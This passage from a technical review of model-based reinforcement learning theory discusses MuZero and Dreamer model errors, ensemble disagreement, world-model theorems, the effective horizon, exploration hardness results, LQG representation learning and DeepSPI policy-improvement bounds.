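MuZero still plays well because its search mostly avoids these unfamiliar actions. At each point in the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

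Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's average value so far, π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, n(a) counts how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c changes slowly with N. An action with a low π(a) gets few visits unless its estimated value is high. These are also the actions for which the model has little data. He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole and found smaller prediction errors along the paths that the policy network favoured than along those of a search that treated all actions alike.

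When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance altogether, search with the learned model worked only partly in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. This test was harsher than normal use because, to isolate the model, they had also replaced MuZero's value network with random simulated play. In Lunar Lander, that play ran for up to 128 steps, while training had covered only 10. The experiment shows that the model cannot replace a simulator, but the model may still be useful within MuZero's usual search.

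Later work helps explain why MuZero tolerates these errors. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an added reconstruction network to see what the latent states represented. Predictions became less accurate with every step, more so in Atari games than in Go and Gomoku. In Gomoku, the search explored moves past the end of the game, but the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten such steps.

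The search averages many value estimates, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted steps were much more accurate than single estimates. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in the same direction, but the errors stayed within a limited range. With thousands of simulations per move, performance kept improving in Go and Gomoku but fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman despite the averaging. Guei and colleagues suggest that the deeper searches accumulated too much model error.

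### Disagreement between models as a warning

MuZero's policy network steers the search away from unreliable predictions only indirectly. A more direct approach is to train an ensemble of several dynamics models and treat a prediction as doubtful if they disagree. This works well for models that predict positions and velocities, because their disagreement tends to grow with their errors over a long rollout.

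In latent models like Dreamer's, the networks in an ensemble can agree closely even when their predictions are wrong. *Biased Dreams* tested this on four control tasks, with an ensemble of five networks and rollouts of 50 steps. Another network was trained to read body positions from the latent state, so that each rollout could be compared with a simulation of the same actions. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing.

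The likely reason is that the rollouts drift towards latent states that were common in training. If a robot is about to fall, the model may predict that it returns to its usual stride. All five networks were trained on many examples of that stride, so they make similar predictions even though the real robot is on the ground. The evidence for this drift comes mostly from looking at plots of the rollouts. But *Biased Dreams* also found that the predicted rewards were systematically too high, as one would expect if the common states came from a policy that was doing well. A policy trained on such rollouts would learn from overly optimistic predictions.

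Disagreement can still help to rank predictions by their error. Vakalis found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error for PreJEPA when the actions came from a policy trained on the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. In another test, disagreement correlated with error at 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Adding a penalty for distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for PreJEPA, but the same formula made it slightly worse for the other two models.

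These tests covered five steps, a tenth the length of the rollouts in *Biased Dreams*, so rollouts had less time to drift back to familiar states. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of errors. Even where disagreement works, a planner can use it to rank two predictions by reliability, but not to determine whether either is accurate enough to be safe.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

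These audits seem to conflict with a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem states that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers didn't build one in.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

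|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof extracts P̂ from the agent's choices between goals, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. The agent can commit either to the door opening at most k times in the next 100 pushes or to it opening more than k times, and its first action shows which goal it has picked. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

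Planning over several steps is essential, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next state while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. In a small test with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average.

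*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, as long as δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that cannot see the full state, but only if the goals refer to the true states. If the goals refer to what the agent observes and all states look the same, for example, an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing how the states differ.

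None of this contradicts the audits, because the audited agents do not meet the theorem's premises. In the tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, each DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2 agent learned a single task, and MuZero likewise learned one game at a time. The theorem applies to agents that can achieve every goal in a large family. It does not imply that an agent must have a world model if all it can do is earn a high reward for swinging up a pole.

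The theorem is also about the policy as a whole, while the audits examine one component, the latent dynamics network. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they say explicitly that this does not show the agent uses it to plan. An agent could have accurate knowledge in its policy and value networks while its latent dynamics make poor predictions, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest as one explanation for their results. Even if an agent met the theorem's premises, the theorem would not guarantee accurate predictions from the network that a planner or safety checker uses.

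Richens and colleagues propose extracting the model from the policy for use in safety work. For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle sequences of 50 subgoals, their bound guarantees only that the estimate of a probability of one half is accurate to within about 0.11. Reducing this error to 0.01 would take sequences of more than 5,500 subgoals. For an accident that follows an action once in a thousand times, the error bound at 50 subgoals is about 0.007, seven times the accident's probability, so the agent could satisfy every premise and still have learned nothing about the accident.

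## Exploration, computation and why the two kinds of method succeed on different tasks

MuZero and DreamerV3 earn high rewards with inaccurate models, and they explore mainly by adding randomness to their choices. In the worst case, this kind of exploration needs exponentially many steps in the task's length. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any learning algorithm there is a deterministic task with A actions and H steps that takes about H·Aᴴ/2 steps of experience to solve. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, that figure exceeds 10²⁵. Yet PPO and DQN, two standard deep-learning agents that explore at random, each solve it in under 1.5 million steps. But PPO failed on the combination lock at every tested length above three.

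### 155 tasks in tabular form

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to find out what separates easy tasks from hard ones, so they needed tasks whose theoretical properties they could calculate exactly. This requires listing every state, and for many benchmarks even the number of states was unknown. They wrote a program to list the states of 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 gridworlds, cutting some episodes short to keep the number of states manageable. The resulting dataset, BRIDGE, has 155 deterministic tasks with 10 to 200 steps and 3 to 18 actions, and the largest tasks have tens of millions of states.

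PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the tasks, and DQN did in 117. The table compares PPO's results with five theoretical bounds on the experience needed. The second column gives the rank correlation between each bound and the number of steps PPO took on the tasks it solved. The third gives the factor by which the bound was typically wrong, and the last shows how often a cut-off on the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

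| Bound, and what it depends on | Correlation | Typical factor | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: actions and episode length | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length: time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window: steps ahead that an agent must consider, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 10⁵ | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration: states × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
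| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

The worst-case bound predicts PPO's success barely better than guessing that PPO always succeeds, which would be right 61% of the time. The optimistic-exploration bound applies to algorithms that deliberately seek out untried actions. Its values are about the right size, but it ranks tasks poorly because PPO does not explore that way.

### The effective horizon

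A surprising pattern led to the last row of the table. For each state and action, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated Q, the expected return from taking that action and then acting at random until the end of the episode. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest Q is optimal, so random play provides enough information to choose well. These tasks include 80 of the 95 that PPO solved and 24 of the 60 that it did not.

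In other tasks the agent has to look a few steps ahead first. Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a simple algorithm, called GORP, that does this:

1. From the current state, it tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the end of the episode, and it repeats this m times.
2. It averages the returns for each sequence and permanently adopts the first action of the best one.
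3. It moves on to the next step of the episode and starts again.

There are H steps to decide, Aᵏ sequences at each, m repetitions and H steps per episode, so GORP uses H²·Aᵏ·m steps of experience in total. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

H_eff = min over k of [k + log_A(m_k)],

which makes the total H²·A^(H_eff). The experience needed is therefore exponential in the effective horizon and not in the length of the episode.

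The effective horizon can be bounded from the task's table of states. Suppose that k steps of lookahead are enough, and that rewards are never negative. Then

k + log_A(m_k) ≤ k + max log_A(Q·V⋆/Δ²) + log_A(6·ln(2HAᵏ)).

Here Q includes the lookahead, V⋆ is the best return available from a state, and Δ is the difference in Q between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over actions and over states that an optimal policy visits. The ratio Q·V⋆/Δ² is about the number of samples needed to detect a difference of Δ, because returns between 0 and V⋆ with an average of Q have a variance of at most Q·V⋆.

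For the Freeway example, the bound gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million steps. That is still over a hundred times more than PPO and DQN needed, but far below 10²⁵.

A task can have a short effective horizon even if the reward comes late. Suppose each correct action earns one point and the agent receives the total only at the end. If the agent acts randomly after its first action, it still scores one point more on average when that first action was correct, and it can detect this difference with a modest number of episodes.

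Laidlaw and colleagues also made 77 versions of the gridworlds with extra rewards for progress. This is a stronger test than comparing different games, because only the rewards change. Predicted and actual changes in learning time had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. With the planning-window bound, the correlation was higher for DQN (0.70) but lower for PPO (0.20).

### Why the lock is hard

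Suppose a combination lock has one correct action out of A at each of its H steps and gives a reward of 1 only for the complete correct sequence. Random play opens the lock with probability 1/Aᴴ⁻¹ after a correct first action and never after a wrong one. Q and Δ therefore both equal 1/Aᴴ⁻¹, and the ratio Q·V⋆/Δ² is Aᴴ⁻¹. Ignoring the small logarithmic term, the effective horizon is 1 + (H − 1) = H, the full length of the lock. Searching exhaustively over the first k steps does not reduce it, because random play must still get the other H − k choices right, and k + (H − k) = H.

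The lock that Du and colleagues used is slightly easier, since two of its four actions are right at each level. The same calculation for its deterministic version gives an effective horizon of about half the lock's length, so the experience needed still grows exponentially with that length.

The lock is easy for an algorithm that explores systematically because it has so few states. A deterministic lock with 100 steps, ten actions, and one good and one bad state at each step has 200 states. Multiplying the numbers of states, actions and steps gives an optimistic-exploration bound of 200,000 environment steps, whereas the effective-horizon bound is about 10¹⁰⁴. The comparison reverses for a task that rewards every correct action but in which each history of actions leads to a new state. With A actions and H steps, such a task has around Aᴴ states, so visiting them all is impossible, but its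 effective horizon is only a few steps. Benchmark games mostly resemble this second task, whereas the standard test for provable algorithms is the lock.

### Random transitions and objections

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to tasks with random transitions. They modified the BRIDGE tasks so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of these tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the best return.

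GORP fails in most of these tasks because it learns a fixed sequence of actions and relies on returning to the same states. Its replacement, SQIRL, trains a network to predict the return of random play from the state and action. It then looks ahead through further rounds of regression, each using the previous network's predictions in its targets. For rewards that total at most 1, the stochastic effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(1/Δ_k²), where Δ_k is the smallest gap between the best and next-best action in any state. The bound on how much experience SQIRL needs is exponential only in this quantity. The bound also assumes that the regression method generalises to new samples from the distribution it trained on, which neural networks usually do.

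This definition covers the 100-step lock of Misra and colleagues, in which chance decides which good state comes next. After a correct first action, random play opens the lock with probability 10⁻⁹⁹. When it fails, the average reward is the same small amount as after a wrong first action, so the gap in expected reward between a correct and a wrong first action is about 10⁻⁹⁹. The formula gives 199 for k = 1. Each extra step of lookahead lowers this by one, to a minimum of 100 at k = 100, which is again the length of the lock.

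SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 modified tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved and none that both failed. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.48 between DQN and PPO. But Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL separately for each task and adjusted PPO and DQN only slightly. Since PPO solved at least 27 tasks that SQIRL did not, PPO must sometimes benefit from something the theory omits.

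The deterministic theory omits generalisation, the use in one state of what an agent has learned in similar ones. Calculating the effective horizon also requires the complete table of states, so a researcher can use it to explain a success but rarely to predict one in a new environment. Its advantage over older bounds also depends on the agent. For DQN, it predicted success in 86% of the deterministic tasks, against 85% for two of those bounds.

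Neither paper tested an agent with a learned latent model. The explanation plausibly extends to MuZero and Dreamer because they also explore largely through randomness, but their search and imagined rollouts might change how far ahead they can feasibly look.

### Coverage from people

Deep agents that solve longer tasks often have help with exploration. DreamerV3 received rewards for milestones on the way to a diamond, and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of human players who had already done the exploring.

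Such data can make the lock much easier to open. Suppose an agent imitates people who know the combination and picks the correct action 90% of the time instead of 10%. It then opens a 100-step lock about once in 38,000 episodes, compared with once in 10¹⁰⁰ for random play. If GORP uses this policy instead of random play, the effective horizon falls from 100 to about 5.5. On 82 of the BRIDGE tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies trained on human data or on related tasks. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in learning time. Three of the four older bounds do not depend on the starting policy.

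The agent inherits this coverage and cannot extend it if it learns only from recordings. Steier describes the usual measure, the concentrability coefficient, which compares how often a new policy visits each state with how well the data represent that state. The number of samples needed grows with this coefficient. If it is infinite, because the policy visits states that the data never contain, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. A provable algorithm builds its policy cover to keep the coefficient from growing too large. All a learner with fixed recordings can do is act cautiously where the data are sparse. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the imitated policy has this effect.

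Learning can fail even when the data have good coverage. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline learning on datasets of up to a billion transitions, collected by a scripted policy. The same algorithms solved the same kinds of task with fewer objects, which suggests that the script explored adequately. On the harder versions, using networks of up to 591 million parameters did not remove the difficulty, and the methods that made progress shortened the horizon over which the agent had to learn.

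### When the state sits behind images

The provable algorithms achieve coverage through their own exploration, but their bounds grow with the number of latent states. When an agent sees the state directly, it can provably learn in a huge state space under many weaker conditions. One is that the optimal values are a linear function of known features. Ideally, any such guarantee would carry over to images, with the number of samples needed growing only polynomially in the original sample complexity and the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders. Amortila and colleagues call this property statistical modularity and prove that most well-studied conditions lack it.

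Their counterexample consists of N binary trees with N leaves each. An episode starts at the root of a random tree, and each action chooses a branch. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches the leaf with the same number as the tree. An agent that knows these rules and sees the tree's number has nothing to learn. But if the observation shows the number shifted by a fixed, unknown amount, there are N possible encoders, and each failed episode rules out only one. With a million possible shifts, the agent needs about half a million episodes on average, although the depth of each tree and the base-2 logarithm of the number of encoders are both only 20.

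Formally, for every N of at least 4, there is a set of N encoders and a single known latent process for which learning requires no episodes when the state is visible and at least on the order of N/log N episodes when it is not. This does not contradict the theorems for block MDPs, which allow the number of episodes to grow with the number of latent states. The example with a million shifts has on the order of a trillion latent states.

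| Condition on the latent process | Does the guarantee carry over to rich observations? |
|---|---|
| Few states | Yes |
| One-step episodes | Yes |
| Known deterministic dynamics | Yes |
| Low-rank transitions | Yes |
| Pushforward coverability, with a set of candidate latent models | Yes |
| Linear in known features | Only if the bound may grow with the number of actions |
| Known random dynamics | No |
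| Optimal values linear in known features | No |
| Low Bellman rank, a limit on the complexity of one-step value errors | No |
| Bisimulation | Open |

Conditions on values tend to fail because an agent can exploit them only with a good encoder, and they provide too little information to learn one. Conditions on transitions sometimes survive. In a low-rank process, the probability of each transition is the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. Pushforward coverability is more general. It requires a single distribution μ over next states such that

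P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C·μ(s′) for every s, a and s′,

with a moderate constant C. The number of episodes needed is then polynomial in C, the number of actions, the horizon and the logarithms of the numbers of candidate encoders and latent models, with a very weak dependence on the number of states. This helps if transitions spread widely. If they are deterministic, however, C is at least the number of states reachable at a given step, so the condition offers no escape for a robot among many movable boxes.

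Amortila and colleagues also studied how to combine any algorithm for visible states with a separately trained encoder. Their procedure alternates between updating the encoder and running the algorithm on its output. It works for every latent process if the agent is shown the true latent states at the end of each training episode, as it could be in a simulator. The trained policy still acts on images alone. With T rounds of K episodes, the extra loss in return is at most about H·K/T times the logarithm of the number of encoders.

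Without that feedback, the encoder and latent dynamics can be trained together so that the predicted latent state matches the encoding of the next observation. LeWorldModel is also trained to achieve this match. But on a lock, an encoder that gives every observation the same code makes perfect predictions until the agent first finds the reward. Amortila and colleagues therefore favour latent models that predict a high return, which leads the agent to test those predictions. Their guarantee assumes that the candidate sets contain the right encoder and latent model, that a further set of models can express the effects of encoder errors, and that some distribution covers the states the agent's policies can reach. With a typical algorithm for visible states, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε¹⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 16,384. It is also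 unclear whether a computer can minimise this loss efficiently.

### Exploration is harder than prediction

Even when few episodes are enough, finding the right encoder may take too much computation. Supervised learning is also intractable in the worst case for rich classes such as neural networks, but gradient descent usually works, so it is more informative to ask whether exploration remains hard when supervised learning is easy.

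*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) gives evidence that exploration can take more computation than supervised learning. The supervised task is regression. The learner sees images with noisy labels whose average depends only on the latent state, and must predict that average for new images. The evidence rests on an assumption from cryptography about the difficulty of finding a secret string of bits. The learner receives random strings, each with an extra bit that records whether the number of positions where both that string and the secret have a 1 is odd or even. Noise flips this extra bit with probability ½ − δ. The paper assumes that the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

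In the simplest version of their construction, each observation contains such a sample with the latent state, 0 or 1, added to the extra bit. A learner with labels can subtract the state, leaving the sample with its original noise. An exploring agent has no labels and can only compare two observations from the same episode, which combines their noise. If δ is 0.01, subtracting a clean label leaves a bit that is wrong 49% of the time, while comparing two observations gives one that is wrong 49.98% of the time.

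The full theorem uses longer episodes. Under the assumption, for any constant c there is a family of block MDPs in which exploring every latent state takes at least (H·A·S·log|Φ|)ᶜ times as much computing time as regression, where S is the number of latent states and |Φ| is the number of candidate encoders. The separation therefore exceeds any fixed polynomial, but the theorem does not show that it is exponential. The theorem also covers only regression on data that policies in those block MDPs could have produced.

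A second theorem covers reward-seeking agents that can call a regression oracle. It shows that if pseudorandom permutations exist, then for some block MDPs an algorithm needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially small error. Pseudorandom permutations are scrambling functions that take nearly exponential time to distinguish from random ones. In these MDPs, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over latent states, so the agent cannot create useful labels by comparing what happens after different actions.

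SQIRL uses only regression and is efficient when the effective horizon is short, so these hard environments must have long effective horizons. Golowich and colleagues also list cases in which reinforcement learning does reduce to regression, including learning from data that already cover every policy and learning in any block MDP with deterministic dynamics. Many standard benchmarks, including the usual Atari games and simulated robots, are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so this hardness result is unlikely to apply to them.

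### Which oracle is enough

Rohatgi and Foster identified two-context regression as what exploration needs beyond ordinary regression. It predicts a label from a pair of images when the label's average depends on the latent states of both. HOMER's classifier solves a problem of this kind when it judges whether one image could follow another. Rohatgi and Foster prove that an oracle for two-context regression is enough to find a policy cover in any block MDP, without HOMER's assumption that every state is reachable. The oracle is also necessary under the mild condition that two of the latent states are always directly visible.

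Ordinary regression is enough if the agent can reset the environment to any observation it has already seen. The agent can then return to the same starting image many times, try each action, and learn to recognise the images that follow. This turns the question about a pair of images into a separate question about a single image for each starting point. A simulator can provide such resets, but they are usually impossible in the physical world.

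Rohatgi and Foster show that, even with resets, the corresponding form of regression is not enough for low-rank processes, which include block MDPs. This result assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to lattice cryptography, is hard.

Their positive results still have enormous constants. For a 20-level lock with three latent states and a target error of 0.1, one internal tolerance in the episodic algorithm is below 10⁻¹⁷⁹. The theorem shows which subroutine matters, but nobody could run the algorithm with those settings.

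Work in 2026 has focused on how often an algorithm calls its oracles. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs only about H·log log T calls over T episodes, but it covers small state spaces and processes linear in their features. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) covers low-rank processes and measures its algorithm's computation by the number and accuracy of supervised-learning calls.

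### Tasks, computation and loose analysis

Differences between the tasks explain most of the successes and failures. Random exploration works when ordinary play reveals which actions are better, and systematic exploration works when there are few latent states to visit. The evidence for this is strong for PPO and DQN on short games but indirect for agents with latent models.

The cryptographic results explain why theorists have to assume oracles, but they concern specially built environments, and neither the locks nor most benchmarks appear to be that hard. The goal of reaching every latent state is a more practical computational obstacle. An Atari game has millions of states by Hausknecht and Stone's estimate, and an algorithm that trains a separate policy for each would need too much computation even with a perfect oracle and the tightest possible analysis.

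The bounds are large because the analysis is loose. On the hundred-step combination lock, for example, they far exceeded the number of episodes the algorithms needed. Better proofs could bring the guarantees closer to practice, but they would not enable PPO to solve a long combination lock or make a policy cover for Atari practical to build.

When the effective horizon is short, an agent can find the best policy without visiting most of the environment, so its data may contain little or nothing about the unvisited parts. A high score on such a task therefore does not bound the learned model's worst-case error.

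## Results that bring proofs and large-scale learning closer together

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap in two ways. Some take a design that practitioners already use, such as MuZero's, and look for a setting simple enough to prove something about it. Others start from a theorem and build an algorithm that can learn from images. Either kind of paper can contain both a theorem and good scores, but the theorem may not cover the code that produced the scores.

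### Learning an encoder from costs alone

The first part of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agent that learns its latent state from costs, much as MuZero learns from rewards and values, can solve a classic problem from control theory when the task has a fixed end. The second part (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to tasks that run indefinitely and to an algorithm closer to MuZero.

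In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the state x is a list of numbers that changes according to

x′ = A·x + B·u + w,  y = C·x + v,

where u is the action, y is the observation, and w and v are Gaussian noise. The cost at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, so it grows with the square of the state and of the action. The agent tries to keep the average cost low, as a helmsman tries to hold a course without working the rudder too hard.

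If an agent knows all the matrices, the standard solution is to use a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate z of the state from past observations and actions. The best action is u = K·z for a fixed matrix K. The estimate is a weighted sum of these observations and actions, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. An encoder for this problem can therefore be a single matrix M applied to the history h of the last few steps.

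The learning agent does not know A, B, C or Q. It proceeds as follows.

1. It takes random actions for T steps and records the observations, actions and costs.
2. For each moment, it adds up the costs of the next several steps, leaving out the part due to the actions. It fits this total with a quadratic function of the recent history, hᵀNh + b.
3. It factors N into MᵀM, and M becomes the encoder. The number of eigenvalues of N that are clearly above zero gives the number of coordinates the latent state needs.
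4. It encodes the recorded histories and fits the latent dynamics by least squares, predicting the next latent state from the current one and the action.
5. It fits the cost matrix for the latent states and solves a standard equation for K.

Step 2 solves for N because this is an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution, whereas fitting M directly would mean minimising a fourth-degree polynomial in its entries. The proof therefore does not need to assume an optimisation oracle. The same simplification is not available for a neural network.

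Summing costs over several steps also matters. Suppose an object has position p and velocity v, its next position is 0.9p + v, and the cost is p². The cost at one step doesn't depend on v, but the sum over two steps, p² + (0.9p + v)², depends on both p and v and is zero only if both are zero. Tian and colleagues call the general condition cost observability: without noise or actions, any nonzero state must produce a nonzero cost within a fixed number of steps. They see this as a formal account of why MuZero benefits from predicting rewards over many steps.

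Under this condition, and with enough data, the encoder trained on costs alone approximates the Kalman filter's whole state estimate, up to a change of coordinates. That is much more than value equivalence requires. But cost observability fails if part of the state never influences the cost, so the theorem does not apply to the delivery robot whose collision never affects the reward.

### When encoder and dynamics use different coordinates

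The algorithm above compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of what followed, which MuZero never does. The second algorithm of Tian and colleagues also learns the dynamics from costs. It fits the total cost from the next step onward as a joint quadratic function of the history and action, then factors the result to obtain the dynamics matrices.

This creates a problem they call coordinate misalignment. After a suitable rescaling, the total cost is the squared length of the latent state, which does not change when the state is rotated or reflected. The encoder and the dynamics come from separate factorisations, so they can end up in different coordinates.

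For example, suppose the latent state has two coordinates. Without any action, the first shrinks by 10% per step and the second by 90%. Starting from (3, 0), the true state moves to (2.7, 0) and then to (2.43, 0), with costs of 7.29 and 5.90. A misaligned model might swap the coordinates with each prediction. Its first prediction is (0, 2.7), which has the correct cost of 7.29. Its second is (0.27, 0), which has a cost of 0.07 instead of 5.90.

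Predicting costs over several steps, as MuZero does over five, can reveal this error, which a one-step loss cannot detect. Because predictions over many steps involve high powers of A and are hard to analyse, Tian and colleagues instead fit one more matrix, which rotates the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next history. The theorem therefore covers a one-step variant of MuZero with an added comparison of latent states, similar to the one in TD-MPC2's loss.

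### How far the LQG theorem reaches

For both algorithms, with high probability, the average cost exceeds the best possible by at most

(a polynomial in the history length, the dimensions and log T) / T,

once T is large enough. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the data halves the bound. Most of the bounds for block MDPs improve more slowly, needing at least four times as many episodes to halve the error.

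The bound also depends on the number of coordinates in the state, not the number of possible states. The robot among ten movable boxes had more than 10²⁴ states, but the boxes' positions add only twenty coordinates. For linear systems, this is an advance over counting states. Pushing a box is not linear, however, because the box doesn't move until the robot touches it.

The observations also have to be linear in the state, apart from noise. Camera images are not, because a ball that moves twice as far does not change each pixel by twice as much. Even if they were, the regression would be huge. A history of ten 84 by 84 greyscale images, with two action values per step, contains 70,580 numbers, so N would have about 2.5 billion distinct entries.

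The theorem also assumes stability, meaning that the system settles down if left alone. This excludes even the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, since the pole falls over without control. Tian and colleagues suggest that a controller that already stabilizes the system could replace this assumption. The theorem further assumes that actions can push the state in every direction. This makes exploration easy, because random actions produce informative data and nothing like a combination lock can occur.

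Even here, learning from costs has weaker guarantees than ordinary system identification, which learns to predict the observations. The two have the same dependence on T, but system identification scales better with the dimensions and needs less data before its guarantee applies. It has a whole observation to predict at every step, whereas the cost-driven method has one number. Tian and colleagues expect the cost-driven approach to have an advantage in more complex settings, where most of the observation is irrelevant to the task.

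### A reward that exists only in the model

The LQG agent collects its data with random actions and then plans once. Deep agents keep changing their policy, so it matters how far a model trained on the old policy's data can be trusted for a new policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong.

Suppose that from one region of an environment, one action leads towards a region where every step earns a reward of 1, and another leads to a region where every reward is negative. The current policy almost never takes the second action, so the bad region hardly appears in the data and errors there add almost nothing to the training loss. If the model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a state in the bad region, planning in the model favours the second action every time, and the agent enters the bad region.

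Their remedy is to limit how much the policy can change at once. Suppose the current policy takes the second action once in 1,000 visits, and each update can multiply an action's probability by at most 1.01. The policy would need more than 600 updates to take that action half the time. The agent collects fresh data after each update, so it has many chances to discover that the reward does not exist.

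### The return-gap theorem

The theory builds on DeepMDP, a method that Gelada and colleagues introduced in 2019. DeepMDP trains an encoder with two losses, the errors in predicting the reward and the next latent state. As Delgrange and colleagues recount, Gelada and colleagues proved that if these losses are small, images with nearby latent states have similar values. But the result holds only for the policy that collected the data. The permitted error for any two states also grows as the policy visits them less often, and in a continuous space the probability of visiting one exact state is usually zero.

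DeepSPI, for "deep safe policy improvement", uses the same two losses. L_R is the average absolute error in reward. L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the true next state. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the environment and the model are both deterministic, it is the distance between the two latent states.

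Let J(π) be the return of a new policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its return in the model. The theorem states that

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ T̄ · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) / (1/D − γ).

Both losses are averages over the old policy's data. T̄ is the average length of an episode under the old policy. D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state, and must be smaller than 1/γ. K limits how fast the value can change between nearby latent states and equals K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P limit how fast the predicted reward and next state can change.

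The condition on D comes from how errors accumulate. The error in a state's value is the current step's error plus the discounted error of the next state. Because the averages come from the old policy, switching to the new one can enlarge each part by a factor of up to D. The next state's error is therefore multiplied by up to γD, and the sum over all later steps stays finite only if γD is below 1.

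The factor T̄ appears because the losses are averages over all visited states, while the return is the value of the starting state. In a 1,000-step episode, the starting state is about one in a thousand of the visited states, so its error could be about 1,000 times the average.

With a discount of 0.99, 1/γ is 1.0101, so no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% in one update. Suppose an agent stays within this limit with D = 1.005, and episodes last 1,000 steps. Then

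T̄ / (1/D − γ) = 1,000 / (0.99502 − 0.99) ≈ 199,000,

and the theorem multiplies the losses by roughly 200,000. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted return is at most 100. Bringing the guaranteed gap below 1 would require an average reward error below about 0.000005, even with perfect transitions. The transition loss has a further factor of K, which is 100 if K_R and K_P are both 1, so it would have to be below about 0.00000005. Leaving the policy unchanged only reduces the factor of 200,000 to 100,000.

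A second theorem shows that a new policy's true improvement over the old one is at least the improvement the model predicts minus an error term. The error term is the sum of the two policies' gaps. In the example, it is about 300,000 times the losses, and an update is guaranteed to help only if the predicted improvement is larger than that.

Users can estimate the losses from data, and Delgrange and colleagues also give a PAC version for discrete latent states that specifies how much data this takes. With the same values, a failure probability of 5% and a tolerance of 1 in the return, their formula requires about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps for a single policy update, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰ frames for MuZero's entire training on an Atari game.

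Still, the theorem replaces the requirement of a small error over all states and actions, which nobody could check, with average errors that an agent can measure while it learns. Its condition on the policy is also explicit, so a reader can check whether an experiment's settings meet it.

### DeepSPI in a maze and on Atari

DeepSPI modifies PPO, which limits policy changes by clipping. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, changing it further in the same direction does not improve PPO's objective. Adding DeepMDP's two losses to PPO weakens this limit, because every change to the encoder also changes what the policy does. DeepSPI instead subtracts the losses from PPO's estimate of how good each action was, so the clipping applies to them too.

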